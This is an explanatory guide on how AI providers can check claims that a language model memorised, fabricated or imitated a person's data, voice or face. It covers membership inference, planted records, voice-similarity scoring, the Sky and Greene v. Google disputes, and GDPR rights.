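*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts WikiMem for commercial products, which don't let outsiders score whole sentences. Its tool, LMP2, has the model complete a sentence that breaks off two characters into the last word. It tries the first two characters of the true answer and 20 random pairs, then measures how consistently the model gives the same value. Staufer and Morehouse compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names on eight models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini Flash 2.0. The models were generally more consistent about the famous people.

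Consistent answers were not always accurate, however. Several models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used, and gave "+1", the North American dialling code, as a phone number. A reviewer who saw the same answer 50 times in a row might take it for a memorised fact, but testing the models with invented names shows that it is a default answer.

The researchers then let 303 EU residents test what GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, associated with their own names. Participants chose which attributes to test and judged the answers themselves. They rated 45% of the model's top guesses as correct, with large differences between attributes:

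| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |
| Convictions | 3 | 33% |

The model did best on attributes that have few possible values or are linked to the person's name. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among the others. It was also higher for information that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) than for other information (32.2%), as we would expect if some of the model's answers came from training data.

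Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing the most common value can't explain the results, because the model was also right about less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool had sent it the first two letters of the true answer, and few eye colours begin with "bl". The tool corrects for what the model would output about an unnamed person, which should remove some of this help, and the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory. For Hanna, the table is mainly a reason not to read too much into a correct home town. She can't conclude anything from the figure for convictions, because it is based on three people.

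In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) accept that nobody can tell from an output alone whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from other clues or guessed from what is common in the population. A correct full date of birth suggests that the date was in the training data, because the chance of guessing it is below 1 in 35,000, but a correct gender suggests very little. The researchers recommend evidence from outside the model, and they asked their participants whether they had ever shared the information online. A provider could ask Hanna the same question.

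### People who share a name

All these tests assume that the name belongs to only one person. If three women called Hanna share her surname, the model may mix up facts about them, and a true statement about one will look like a fabrication about another. Staufer and colleagues note that a model can also give a person the attributes of someone famous with a similar name.

A name may not be enough to identify a person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark about historical figures of the Mongol world, includes five pairs of records in which two different people have exactly the same name. Five language models got every pair wrong when they saw only the names. With historical context added, such as dates and family ties, one model told four of the pairs apart and declined to decide on the fifth. Five pairs are very few, and medieval nobles are an unusual test case, but the problem is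 general because identical names contain nothing that distinguishes the people who have them.

The reviewer needs details from Hanna, such as her profession, her years at the radio station and any towns she has lived in. They can then run the prompt with and without these details. If the conviction appears for the bare name but not for "Hanna the physiotherapist", it likely comes from a namesake, especially if the model adds an age or a city that fits the namesake. If it appears both times, the model may have attached the conviction to the wrong Hanna or made it up.

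Added details may steer the model towards stereotypes. If the prompt names Hanna's town, the answer may reflect what the model has learned about the town. The reviewer can check for this by pairing the same details with the invented names.

### Searching the training data

If the provider still has the training data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person before testing whether the model has memorised anything about them. Searching billions of pages can be difficult. CNIL gives the example of a developer that keeps an index of the web addresses it collected and asks the claimant for the addresses of the relevant pages. Hanna could send a link to the station's old staff page, and the provider could look it up in the index without searching the full text for her name.

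The provider must search the version of the data that the model trained on, because a search of the raw downloads could find a page that the model never saw. *On the Privacy of LLMs* gives the example of the Enron emails, which lost some contact details when developers cleaned the collection and removed duplicates for a training set called The Pile. To tell leaked addresses from fabricated ones, the researchers counted an address as real only if it appeared in both the original emails and the processed version.

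A match makes memorisation possible but doesn't prove it. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data, since limited capacity or randomness in training may prevent it from retaining an item. If the search turns up a page about Hanna's home town, the reviewer can give the model the page's opening text up to the town's name and see whether it continues with the original wording. One correct word could be a guess, but several sentences of exact wording are hard to explain unless the model learned them from that page or a copy.

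If a thorough search finds no match, that is good evidence that the model made the statement up. The reviewer should search for Hanna's name together with "fraud" and related words, including common misspellings, in every language she has worked in. A search for the chatbot's exact sentence would miss paraphrases and the court reports that Hanna read on air. A deployer that adapted another company's model may be able to search only the data it added.

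A provider that has deleted its training data can still use what it knows about the kinds of sources it trained on. According to CNIL, it can anticipate from these what kinds of personal data the model may have stored and choose its prompts accordingly. If it trained on local news sites, an obvious first step is to prompt the model for details from court reports.

### Membership inference, planted records and influence estimates

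Researchers also use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data. The basic method relies on models' tendency to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they were not trained on. CNIL mentions such tests as a way to determine, in some cases, whether a model has learned information about a person.

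Membership inference attacks, which test whether an item was in a model's training data, perform poorly on large language models. Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random item from the training data than to a random item from outside it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts from before and after a certain point in the training of Pythia models, to keep the two groups as similar as possible. None of the methods did significantly better than 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a stronger method that requires training many more models for comparison. It worked, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, for models with at most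 a billion weights.

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why these tests are hard. A single text leaves a weak signal because it appears rarely among a vast number of others during training. Web text is also full of near-copies, so a page outside the training data may overlap heavily with pages inside it. If the provider left out Hanna's staff page but included a directory that copied it, telling her that the page was not in the training data would be correct but misleading, because the model was still trained on the copied information about her.

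Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a person, rather than a particular text, was in the training data. They give the model a name and 20 related names, places or dates, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with the clues reordered or some left out. If the answers agree with each other, they conclude that the person was in the training data. On one open model, the AUC reached 0.97. The best variant detected 72.5% of people in the training data at a threshold that would wrongly flag only 1% of those outside it.

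These impressive results come from an easy comparison. The people in the training data had Wikipedia pages, and the others were invented. Zhu and Yang made each invented name by joining halves of two real names, and they took each clue from a different, unrelated page. One larger model's output described such a list as looking like a random assortment. The clues about a real private person missing from the training data would fit together, and a model could give consistent answers by repeating them. The study doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag such a person, which is the error rate that matters for Hanna. Even a correct result would show only that the training data included something about her, possibly just her clinic's opening hours.

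*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) also focuses mainly on error rates. To show that a positive result is convincing, a claimant would have to know how often the test gives a positive result when the model was not trained on her data. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without her data, which she can't do and which would be very expensive for the provider. Comparing her page with pages written after the model was trained doesn't solve the problem, because newer pages differ in other ways, such as the events they mention.

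Zhang and colleagues show that planted test records can give sound proof that a model was trained on particular data. Suppose a website adds a random number to each article before anyone collects the articles for training. Later, it compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities of all the numbers that could have been drawn. If there were 1,000 possibilities and the real number ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000, because a model that wasn't trained on the number would be no more likely to rank it first than any other. More generally, if any rank from 1 to *k* counts as a positive result, the limit is *k* divided by the number of possibilities.

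The number has to be random, and someone has to plant it before training. Nobody did that for Hanna's staff page, so the method can't help her now. Providers can plant invented records in their own training data, but as Grasshoff and colleagues point out, knowing how often a model leaks such records may not be enough to answer one person's request. If a model repeats 2% of planted phone numbers, Hanna still doesn't know whether it repeats hers.

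An influence estimate describes how much less probable a particular output would have been without a particular training item. Retraining the model without each item in turn would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the answer from how each item changes the weights during training. These methods are still a research topic, and they work poorly when training items repeat the same claim. If 20 websites repeat the same false claim about Hanna, removing any one of them would barely change the output, so each might receive an estimate close to zero even though together they caused the error. The reviewer can treat a high estimate as a lead and read the document.

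A provider that still has its training data will usually learn more by searching it than by using membership inference. If the provider has deleted the data, membership inference may add a little to the prompt tests, but it can't replace the missing documents.

### What the provider can tell the claimant

CNIL says the provider must tell Hanna if the tests confirm that the model memorised data about her. If she has asked for a copy of her data, the provider should give her the results in an understandable form, with examples of outputs that contain her data.

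Often the tests will not settle the matter. In that case, CNIL recommends telling the person that it is not impossible that the model has memorised training data about them. If the provider still has the training data and has found the person there, it should confirm that it used their data for training and that the model may have stored them. (Whether a provider may instead rely on Article 11 GDPR, which concerns controllers that cannot identify a person, is a separate legal question.)

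A provider that has done the tests can say much more than "not impossible", which is accurate but vague. It could tell Hanna that the home town appeared in 40 of 300 answers with search off, and that the model also gave that town for invented people with her surname. It could add that the training data include her old staff page, so the model may have memorised the town, inferred it or both. It might also report that the conviction appeared only with search on and came from an article about another woman, and give her the link. If the conviction didn't appear at all, the provider should say that the rate was below about 1% on average across the ten wordings tested, and give the model version and date.

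The provider should also say in its reply which tests it left out and why. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that tests based only on a model's answers can lead a reviewer to conclude wrongly that the model holds no data about someone. If Hanna knows which prompts the reviewer tried, she can send the one her patient used.

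## How can a provider tell whether a synthetic voice or face is a particular person's?

Hanna's third complaint concerns the narrator in the audio app. She is really making three claims, and the app's maker has to check them separately:

- **Resemblance:** the narrator's voice is acoustically close to hers.
- **Recognition:** people who hear the narrator think it is her.
- **Use:** somebody fed recordings of her into the system.

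Each claim can be true without the others. An actress may sound very much like Hanna even though nobody at the company has ever heard Hanna's broadcasts. A model may have trained on thousands of hours of regional radio, including Hanna's, and still sound nothing like her. A poor imitation may still fool listeners if it copies her usual sign-off.

Some lawsuits concern only whether a company used people's voices to develop its technology, so measuring how much a product sounds like one of those people would not decide them. For example, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026), book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology.

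| Claim | Evidence that helps most | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | A voice or face comparison, tested on synthetic samples | The reactions of friends who already suspect a copy |
| Recognition | A blind test with people who know the claimant | A similarity score |
| Use | Upload logs, casting contracts, session recordings, training records | A similarity score, or listeners' opinions |

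### How software compares two voices

Developers train a speaker recognition network on recordings of thousands of people until it can tell them apart. They then remove its last step, which picks a name, and use the numbers from the step before it as the embedding. The SpeechBrain toolkit's version of ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used open model, produces 192 numbers for each clip. Two clips of the same person should give similar numbers even if the words differ. Face recognition networks do much the same with photographs.

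Software usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score, which lies between −1 and 1. If each voice had two numbers instead of 192, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

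Recordings of different people usually have a cosine similarity near zero, and recordings of one person score much higher, but the typical values depend on the network and the recordings. A score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that two voices are 60% alike, or that there is a 60% chance they belong to one person. Each network needs its own threshold, above which the software reports a match. SpeechBrain's default is 0.25. Nvidia's software for another model, TitaNet, converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to 0.4 on the original scale.

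The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly classifies as a match. A higher threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches occur at the same rate.

### What a match is worth

Suppose the app's maker chooses a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%, compares the narrator with Hanna's old broadcasts and gets a match. The 0.1% is how often a different person would match, so it doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the voice is Hanna's. If a million other women have a comparable language, age and accent, about 1,000 of them would match the narrator too. Without any other evidence, Hanna would be one candidate among roughly 1,001.

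Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the score is under two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(score if the voice comes from Hanna) / P(score if it comes from someone else)

To get the odds that the voice comes from Hanna, we multiply this ratio by the prior odds, the odds before anyone looked at the score. Suppose a score like hers occurs in 20% of comparisons between a synthetic voice and the person behind it, but in only 0.02% of comparisons with someone else. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000, even a ratio this high raises them only to 1 to 1, a 50% chance that the voice comes from Hanna.

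A match at a false match rate of 0.1% has a likelihood ratio of at most 1,000, because a true source can't match more than 100% of the time. The odds that the match is correct depend as much on the number of possible sources as on the quality of the software. If Hanna is one of a million possible sources, the odds that she is the source are about 1 to 1,000 after a match. If the maker can show that the voice must come from one of about 1,000 newsreaders, the same match gives about even odds.

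Other evidence can then change the odds considerably. Suppose the odds are even that the voice comes from Hanna, and an upload log contains a clip from her station. If that is 50 times more likely when the voice comes from her, the odds become 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the maker instead produces another actress's contract and recordings, which are 100 times more likely when the voice comes from someone else, the probability falls to about 1%.

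This multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Four recognition networks trained on similar data and examining the same clips will tend to make the same mistakes, so four matches provide much less than four times the evidence of one. The alert from Hanna's friends is not independent of the score either, because people complain when somebody notices a resemblance. If 10,000 current and former presenters have friends who use the app, the few who happen to sound most like the narrator are the ones who will hear about it. We should therefore expect high scores among claimants even if every resemblance is a coincidence.

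### Error rates on real and synthetic samples

Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck introduced ECAPA-TDNN in 2020 and reported an equal error rate of 0.87% on VoxCeleb1, a test set of celebrity interviews from YouTube. The rate was 2.12% on a harder version that compares only people of the same sex and nationality. Newer systems have rates below 0.5% on the standard version. The harder version is more relevant to Hanna, but it is probably still too easy because newsreaders learn to speak in similar ways.

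Face recognition is more accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms at false match rates as low as one in a million. At that rate, the best ones miss well under 1% of true matches on good photographs, such as visa photos, but about 80 people in a country of 80 million would still match a given picture by accident. In 2019, NIST found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic groups than in others, depending on the algorithm.

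These figures all come from comparisons between real people and may not hold for synthetic samples, because a generator can lose some of what makes a voice distinctive. When Microsoft researchers presented the speech generator VALL-E in 2023, they gave it three-second samples of people who were not in its training data. Its imitations had an average similarity of 0.58 to the samples, compared with 0.75 for real recordings of the same people. A threshold that suits human recordings may therefore miss some deliberate copies. The experiment also shows that an imitation can score fairly high even if the developer never used that person's recordings for training.

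Results for faces can depend on the face-matching software. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021) used five face matchers to test whether StyleGAN2, which generates portraits of people who don't exist, passes on identity information from its training photographs. They found leakage with some matchers but not others. A provider and a claimant using different matchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

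Providers can address part of this problem by using synthetic voices whose source they know. The app's maker could compare each of its licensed actresses with the synthetic voice it made from her, to see how true sources score. It could then compare each synthetic voice with all the other actresses, to see how often a stranger scores as high as Hanna did. With 50 actresses, that gives 2,450 comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 0.1%, only two or three would be false matches, so the maker could recognise a rate of 5% but could not measure a rate of 0.1% with any precision. It should also process all the recordings the same way, since an old radio broadcast and a clean studio file differ in ways that have nothing to do with the speaker.

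### Would people take the voice for hers?

A similarity score can't answer this question, because people don't listen the way software does. In a study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), participants judged an AI clone and its real counterpart to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. People readily accept a good clone, but people who don't know the person are also poor judges of identity in general. On the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which asks whether two photographs of unfamiliar people show the same person, participants average about 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

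People are much better at identifying faces and voices they know well, so Hanna's former listeners are better witnesses than the public, provided nobody has told them what to listen for. The maker could play the narrator, several other synthetic voices and some real presenters to regular listeners of her station, and ask whether they recognise anyone. If 60 of 200 listeners named Hanna when they heard the narrator, and only 4 named her when they heard another synthetic voice, that would be good evidence that the narrator makes people think of her. Asking "Does this sound like Hanna?" would be much less informative, because listeners might say yes to any woman with a similar accent.

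The result can depend on who is asked. Almost nobody in a national sample would name Hanna, because few people outside her region have heard of her, but her own patients might still mistake the synthetic version for her. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, the law professor James Grimmelmann raises the related question for courts of whether a claimant's voice is famous enough for ordinary people to recognise it.

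### Contracts, session recordings and training records

To find out whether anyone used Hanna's recordings, the maker should first check whether the narrator is a stock voice or one that a user created. If a user created it, the system may still have the reference clip, and staff can listen to it. For an image, if the user typed Hanna's name or uploaded her photograph, staff can see that in the log and don't need face matching.

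The maker of a stock voice should have a contract with the actress and recordings of her sessions. The contract shows whom the maker hired, when, and for what purpose, but not which recordings went into the product, so the maker also needs the list of files from the training run that created the voice. If the list contains only the actress's sessions, and her voice scores 0.75 against the narrator's while Hanna's scores 0.5, the maker has a convincing explanation for the voice.

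The company could still have asked the actress to imitate Hanna. The casting notice, audition notes and director's instructions would help show whether it did, which matters because the law may treat an intentional sound-alike differently from an accidental one. Hanna's broadcasts could also have been in the training data of the general speech model that the company later adapted to the actress. In that case the company did use Hanna's recordings, even though the narrator's voice is the actress's.

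The maker can check the general model by searching its file lists for the station's web addresses. Audio fingerprinting, which identifies songs from short excerpts, can find copies of known broadcasts under other file names. The maker could also search for Hanna's voice by embedding, which may find recordings she has forgotten. But in a large collection, this search would also return clips of many strangers, and someone would have to listen to the results.

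A generated picture sometimes shows that a particular photograph was in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested the image generator Stable Diffusion on 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated pictures in its training data and recovered near-identical copies of about a hundred, including a portrait of a named woman. In such a copy, the pose, background and lighting match the original, which a chance resemblance between two faces could not explain. A reviewer should therefore compare the whole picture, not only the face, with the claimant's photographs.

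### OpenAI's Sky voice

A provider can use casting records and an acoustic comparison to answer different parts of a complaint, as the dispute over the ChatGPT voice Sky shows. OpenAI introduced Sky in September 2023 as one of five voices. In May 2024, the company used Sky to demonstrate its new model GPT-4o, and many listeners thought the voice sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI system in the film *Her*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

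Johansson said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and she had declined. She said he contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another professional actress speaking in her natural voice.

NPR commissioned a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, which leaves about a dozen actresses who were at least as close. The lab's models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar to Sky than Johansson was. The researchers also found that Sky's voice was slightly higher and more expressive than Johansson's, which was breathier. They concluded that the voices were similar but probably not identical.

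The casting records are better evidence of where the voice came from. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI hired the actress months before Altman approached Johansson, and that the casting notice mentioned neither Johansson nor the film. The newspaper also listened to short recordings of her first voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

These records make it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's recordings. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI wanted a voice like hers. A company with hundreds of applicants can choose an actress who already sounds like someone without telling her to imitate them, and *Her* was already ten years old at the time of casting. Altman's post also makes it harder to judge how many listeners would have thought of Johansson unprompted.

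### *Greene v. Google*

In David Greene's lawsuit over NotebookLM, the public has a similarity score but no casting records. Greene filed his *Complaint* (2026) in Santa Clara County, California, on 23 January, and it makes all three claims. He accuses Google of training the tool on his recordings and argues that, "regardless of the precise technical means used", the male voice is so similar to his that ordinary listeners reasonably believe it is him.

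Greene has some good evidence that listeners recognised him. Besides the messages from friends and colleagues, his complaint quotes a reviewer at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who wrote that one voice sounded "eerily like" him. Mike Pesca, a podcast host who used to work with Greene, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had recognised him immediately. But the newspaper also found listeners who thought the voice sounded like Leo Laporte, a former technology podcaster. Another review in the complaint compares the flow of the conversation to "your typical NPR explainer", a description that would fit many of Greene's colleagues as well as him.

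Greene relies on a forensic company, which he does not name, for evidence of resemblance. According to the complaint, its tests gave "a confidence rating of 53-60% (on a -100% to 100% scale)" that Google had used his voice to train the software. An exhibit lists scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.53 from four recognition models.

The company's confidence scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. They can't be probabilities, because the scale starts at −100%. Someone who reads the 53% as a probability will probably think the evidence is weak, only slightly better than a coin toss, but it is quite high as a measure of resemblance. Greene's SpeechBrain score of 0.53 is more than twice that toolkit's default threshold for a match, although the threshold is meant for human recordings.

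How much such a score means depends on how often other presenters get one. The company compared the male voice with only four other men from NPR, and the highest score was 0.35, for A Martínez of *Morning Edition*. This suggests that the voice is not equally close to everyone at NPR. But if none of four presenters reaches Greene's score, the share of presenters who would reach it could still be as high as about one half, with 95% confidence. A test with several hundred male presenters would be far more informative.

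The threshold also seems to differ between the documents. According to the complaint, the company treats any score above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. In the scanned exhibit, the figure appears to be 30%. At 30%, Martínez would also count as a likely source of the voice. Greene and Martínez would also count as likely the same person, since one comparison between the two men gave 0.34.

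A synthetic voice's resemblance to a person's voice does not show that the model was trained on that person. VALL-E imitated people it had never trained on, and an actor can sound like Greene without any software. The weakest inferences in Greene's case are therefore the forensic company's chief executive's conclusion that Google trained the model on Greene's voice and the complaint's argument that his mannerisms could not appear in the output unless they had been in the training data.

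Google's reply that it hired an actor would be much stronger if the actor's session recordings scored clearly higher than Greene's broadcasts for similarity to the NotebookLM voice. That result would not show whether Google had also trained a more general speech model on public radio.

Greene may not have to prove that Google copied his recordings. In March 2026, Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his claims were about copying the recordings and were therefore displaced by federal copyright law. On 23 July, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), he held that the claims concern the tool's output (Greene's likeness) rather than its input, and that copying was only one way Google could have carried out the alleged misappropriation.

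Breyer compared the case to singer Bette Midler's lawsuit against Ford, which had hired another singer to imitate her in a commercial. Google objected that a human had done the imitating in Midler's case. The US District Court for the Northern District of California said that makes no difference, because the earlier decision was about imitating a voice in general. The order settled only which court should hear the case, not whether the two voices are similar enough for Greene to win.

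The state court's October ruling, which Coats reported on the 29th, doesn't decide that either. A judge ruling on a demurrer assumes that the complaint's facts are true, so this one did not need to weigh the forensic scores or Google's account of the actor. The case is continuing, so Greene can ask for the contract, the session recordings and the training records in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

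Those documents will also affect which remedy makes sense. Greene asks the court to order Google to delete data it acquired from him and to stop offering products that rely on it. If the voice comes entirely from the actor's sessions, deleting Greene's data would not change it, and he would need an order requiring Google to replace the voice.

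## What does European data protection law require the provider to do?

Once a provider has checked a complaint, it has to decide what it owes the claimant. Suppose its tests show that, even with web search off, the chatbot sometimes names Hanna's home town and sometimes mentions the fraud conviction. Her old staff page is in the training data, but nothing there supports the conviction. Under the GDPR, the provider would work through six questions:

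1. Is there personal data, and where?
2. Is the provider the controller?
3. Can it identify the claimant in the data?
4. Which right has the claimant used?
5. Does an exception apply?
6. By when must it reply?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Hanna's staff page clearly qualifies. Lawyers and regulators have disagreed about whether the model's weights qualify, and whether invented statements like the one about fraud do.

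### Do the weights contain personal data?

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. A language model splits text into tokens and stores mathematical relations between them, and the authority considered these too abstract to be information about anyone in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's view that a model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". On this view, a company that only stores a model isn't processing personal data. People can still request access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

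Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree common positions, came to a different conclusion. Ireland's authority had asked it when a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both that somebody could extract from it personal data about people in the training set and that queries could bring out such data, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and decide case by case.

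Some models fail this test by design. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* quotes the EDPB's example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. If the audio app's maker had fine-tuned a speech model on Hanna's broadcasts, the resulting model would contain her personal data, but if it had fine-tuned the model only on the actress's sessions, the personal data added in that step would be the actress's.

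CNIL considers that large language models trained on public sources generally aren't anonymous, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. If a model isn't anonymous, people's rights apply to it as well as to the training data. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) likewise argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* that a model that has memorised personal data is itself personal data.

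The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It thinks a model contains only the small amount of personal data that it memorised because the data appeared often in training. Accessing that data requires a suitable prompt, and whether anyone is reasonably likely to use one depends on the application.

What people can extract from a model matters more than whether they can read Hanna's name in its weights. Hamburg was right that they can't, but the same is true of an encrypted file. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, output real Enron email addresses that don't follow a standard pattern, which is hard to explain unless the model had stored them. The authority seems to have changed its position. Pesch (2025), in a response to a consultation on language models, cites two independent sources who said it explicitly gave up its earlier view at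 a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

VISCHER's position fits the evidence on memorisation best, since models memorise data about some people and not others. A model may fail the EDPB's test because it has stored data about politicians, yet contain nothing about Hanna.

Under Hamburg's 2024 view, Hanna could ask the provider to stop its chatbot from naming her home town, but she would have no claim concerning the weights. She may have such a claim under the EDPB's view, which matters if other companies can download the model and run it without the provider's filters. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind courts, but if a national authority departs from it, the EDPB can settle the matter with a binding decision.

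### Is a fabricated statement personal data?

In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about a ChatGPT answer that accused a Norwegian man of murdering two of his children. The answer gave his full name and details that resembled his real life, but the crime and the prison sentence were invented. Ireland's authority is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen and Meyerdierks's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026). They conclude that whether such a statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

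The argument against treating the chatbot's claim as personal data is that nobody ever recorded this information about the man. The model put together a plausible series of words, and Jansen and Meyerdierks stress that the result is new information, not a copy of a mistake in the training data. But this argument mainly concerns the model's weights. Once the chatbot has produced the sentence, a named man stands accused of murder in a text that readers can act on.

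The GDPR's definition of personal data also does not require the information to be true. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make little sense if false information about a person were not personal data. Regulators seem to take the same view. CNIL mentions people who object because a model wrongly attributes a crime to them or describes them as dead. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, would apply the GDPR's accuracy principle to the output of models that are expected to produce personal data.

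The test Jansen and Meyerdierks propose works well in simple cases. If a user asks for a crime story about a swindling physiotherapist called Hanna, the answer is fiction. But if a user asks who Hanna is and the chatbot says she was convicted of fraud, the answer appears to be fact, and a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't change that. The test is harder to apply when somebody shares a screenshot of the story without the prompt, because the story then looks factual. It would be reasonable to judge the answer in its original context and hold the person who removed that context responsible for any false impression this creates.

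So the chatbot's statement that Hanna committed fraud is very probably personal data, even if the model contains no record of it. She can invoke her rights over the statement, and the provider has to comply by stopping the chatbot from producing it again, because it can't search for a record and delete it.

### Which company is the controller?

Article 4 defines the controller by what a company decides, so a contract that calls another company the controller doesn't settle who the controller is. According to the EDPB draft, a developer that hires another firm to collect web pages for training according to its instructions is generally the controller. If the developer obtains a ready-made collection, the supplier is responsible for collecting the pages and the developer for training on them. The two are joint controllers if they decide on the purposes and means together.

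Hanna's provider chose to train on the staff page, so it is responsible for that use and can't avoid her request by saying that another company copied the page. It is less clear who is responsible for a deployer's chatbot, and CNIL has promised separate guidance on how providers and deployers should divide the work. An organisation may refuse a request if it isn't the controller, so a claimant who doesn't know which company is responsible should write to both.

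### When a provider says it cannot identify the claimant

A company can train a language model without knowing who the people in its data are. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, it then has no duty to keep or acquire extra information only to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it can't identify a claimant, the rights in Articles 15 to 20 don't apply unless the claimant provides information that makes identification possible. Those articles don't include the right to object, which is in Article 21, but Article 12 allows a company to refuse an objection on the same ground.

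CNIL readily accepts this argument. For example, a company doesn't have to leave faces unblurred in a set of photographs so that people can find themselves later. If it can't identify people, it also doesn't have to keep its training data just to handle their requests. CNIL also thinks that providers generally can't yet find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. The provider must tell claimants about the difficulty, where possible, and let them supply more information.

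Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this guidance would create a dangerous loophole, because any provider could refuse every request by saying that its weights are unreadable. They also see a problem with the opposite extreme, since tests that try to extract one person's data from a model may expose someone else's. However, they overstate Article 11 when they describe it as prohibiting companies from processing extra information to identify someone. The article only says that companies are not obliged to do so.

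Hanna has given the provider her name, her profession, links to the chats and the address of the staff page. The provider has also reproduced both statements, so it can hardly claim not to know who they are about. It could still rely on Article 11 if she asked for a complete list of facts about her in the weights, because no current method could produce one.

### Which right should the claimant use?

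Four rights are relevant to Hanna's complaint, and she can use several of them in one request.

| Right | What Hanna could ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her data, where they came from and what the provider's tests found | The provider may no longer know the exact source |
| Rectification (Article 16) | An end to the false statement about fraud | The model has no separate entry to correct |
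| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion of the staff page from the training data and of her home town from the model | She needs one of the legal grounds for erasure |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to the use of her data for training or in answers | She must give reasons, and the provider's grounds may outweigh them |

An access request is a sensible start if she doesn't know what the provider has. According to CNIL, a provider that can identify her in a training set should give her extracts from it if she needs them to use her other rights, as long as this doesn't harm other people's rights or reveal trade secrets. The provider doesn't have to have recorded the web address of every page, but if it hasn't, it must tell her what it does know about its sources.

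Erasure is more complicated because Article 17 applies only on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. Hanna never gave consent, so she can't withdraw it. Companies that train on web data usually rely instead on legitimate interest, a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interest in the data against the interests of the people concerned. Most claimants therefore seek erasure by objecting to the processing. If Hanna objects for reasons relating to her situation, the provider must stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. If it can't, she also has a ground for erasure.

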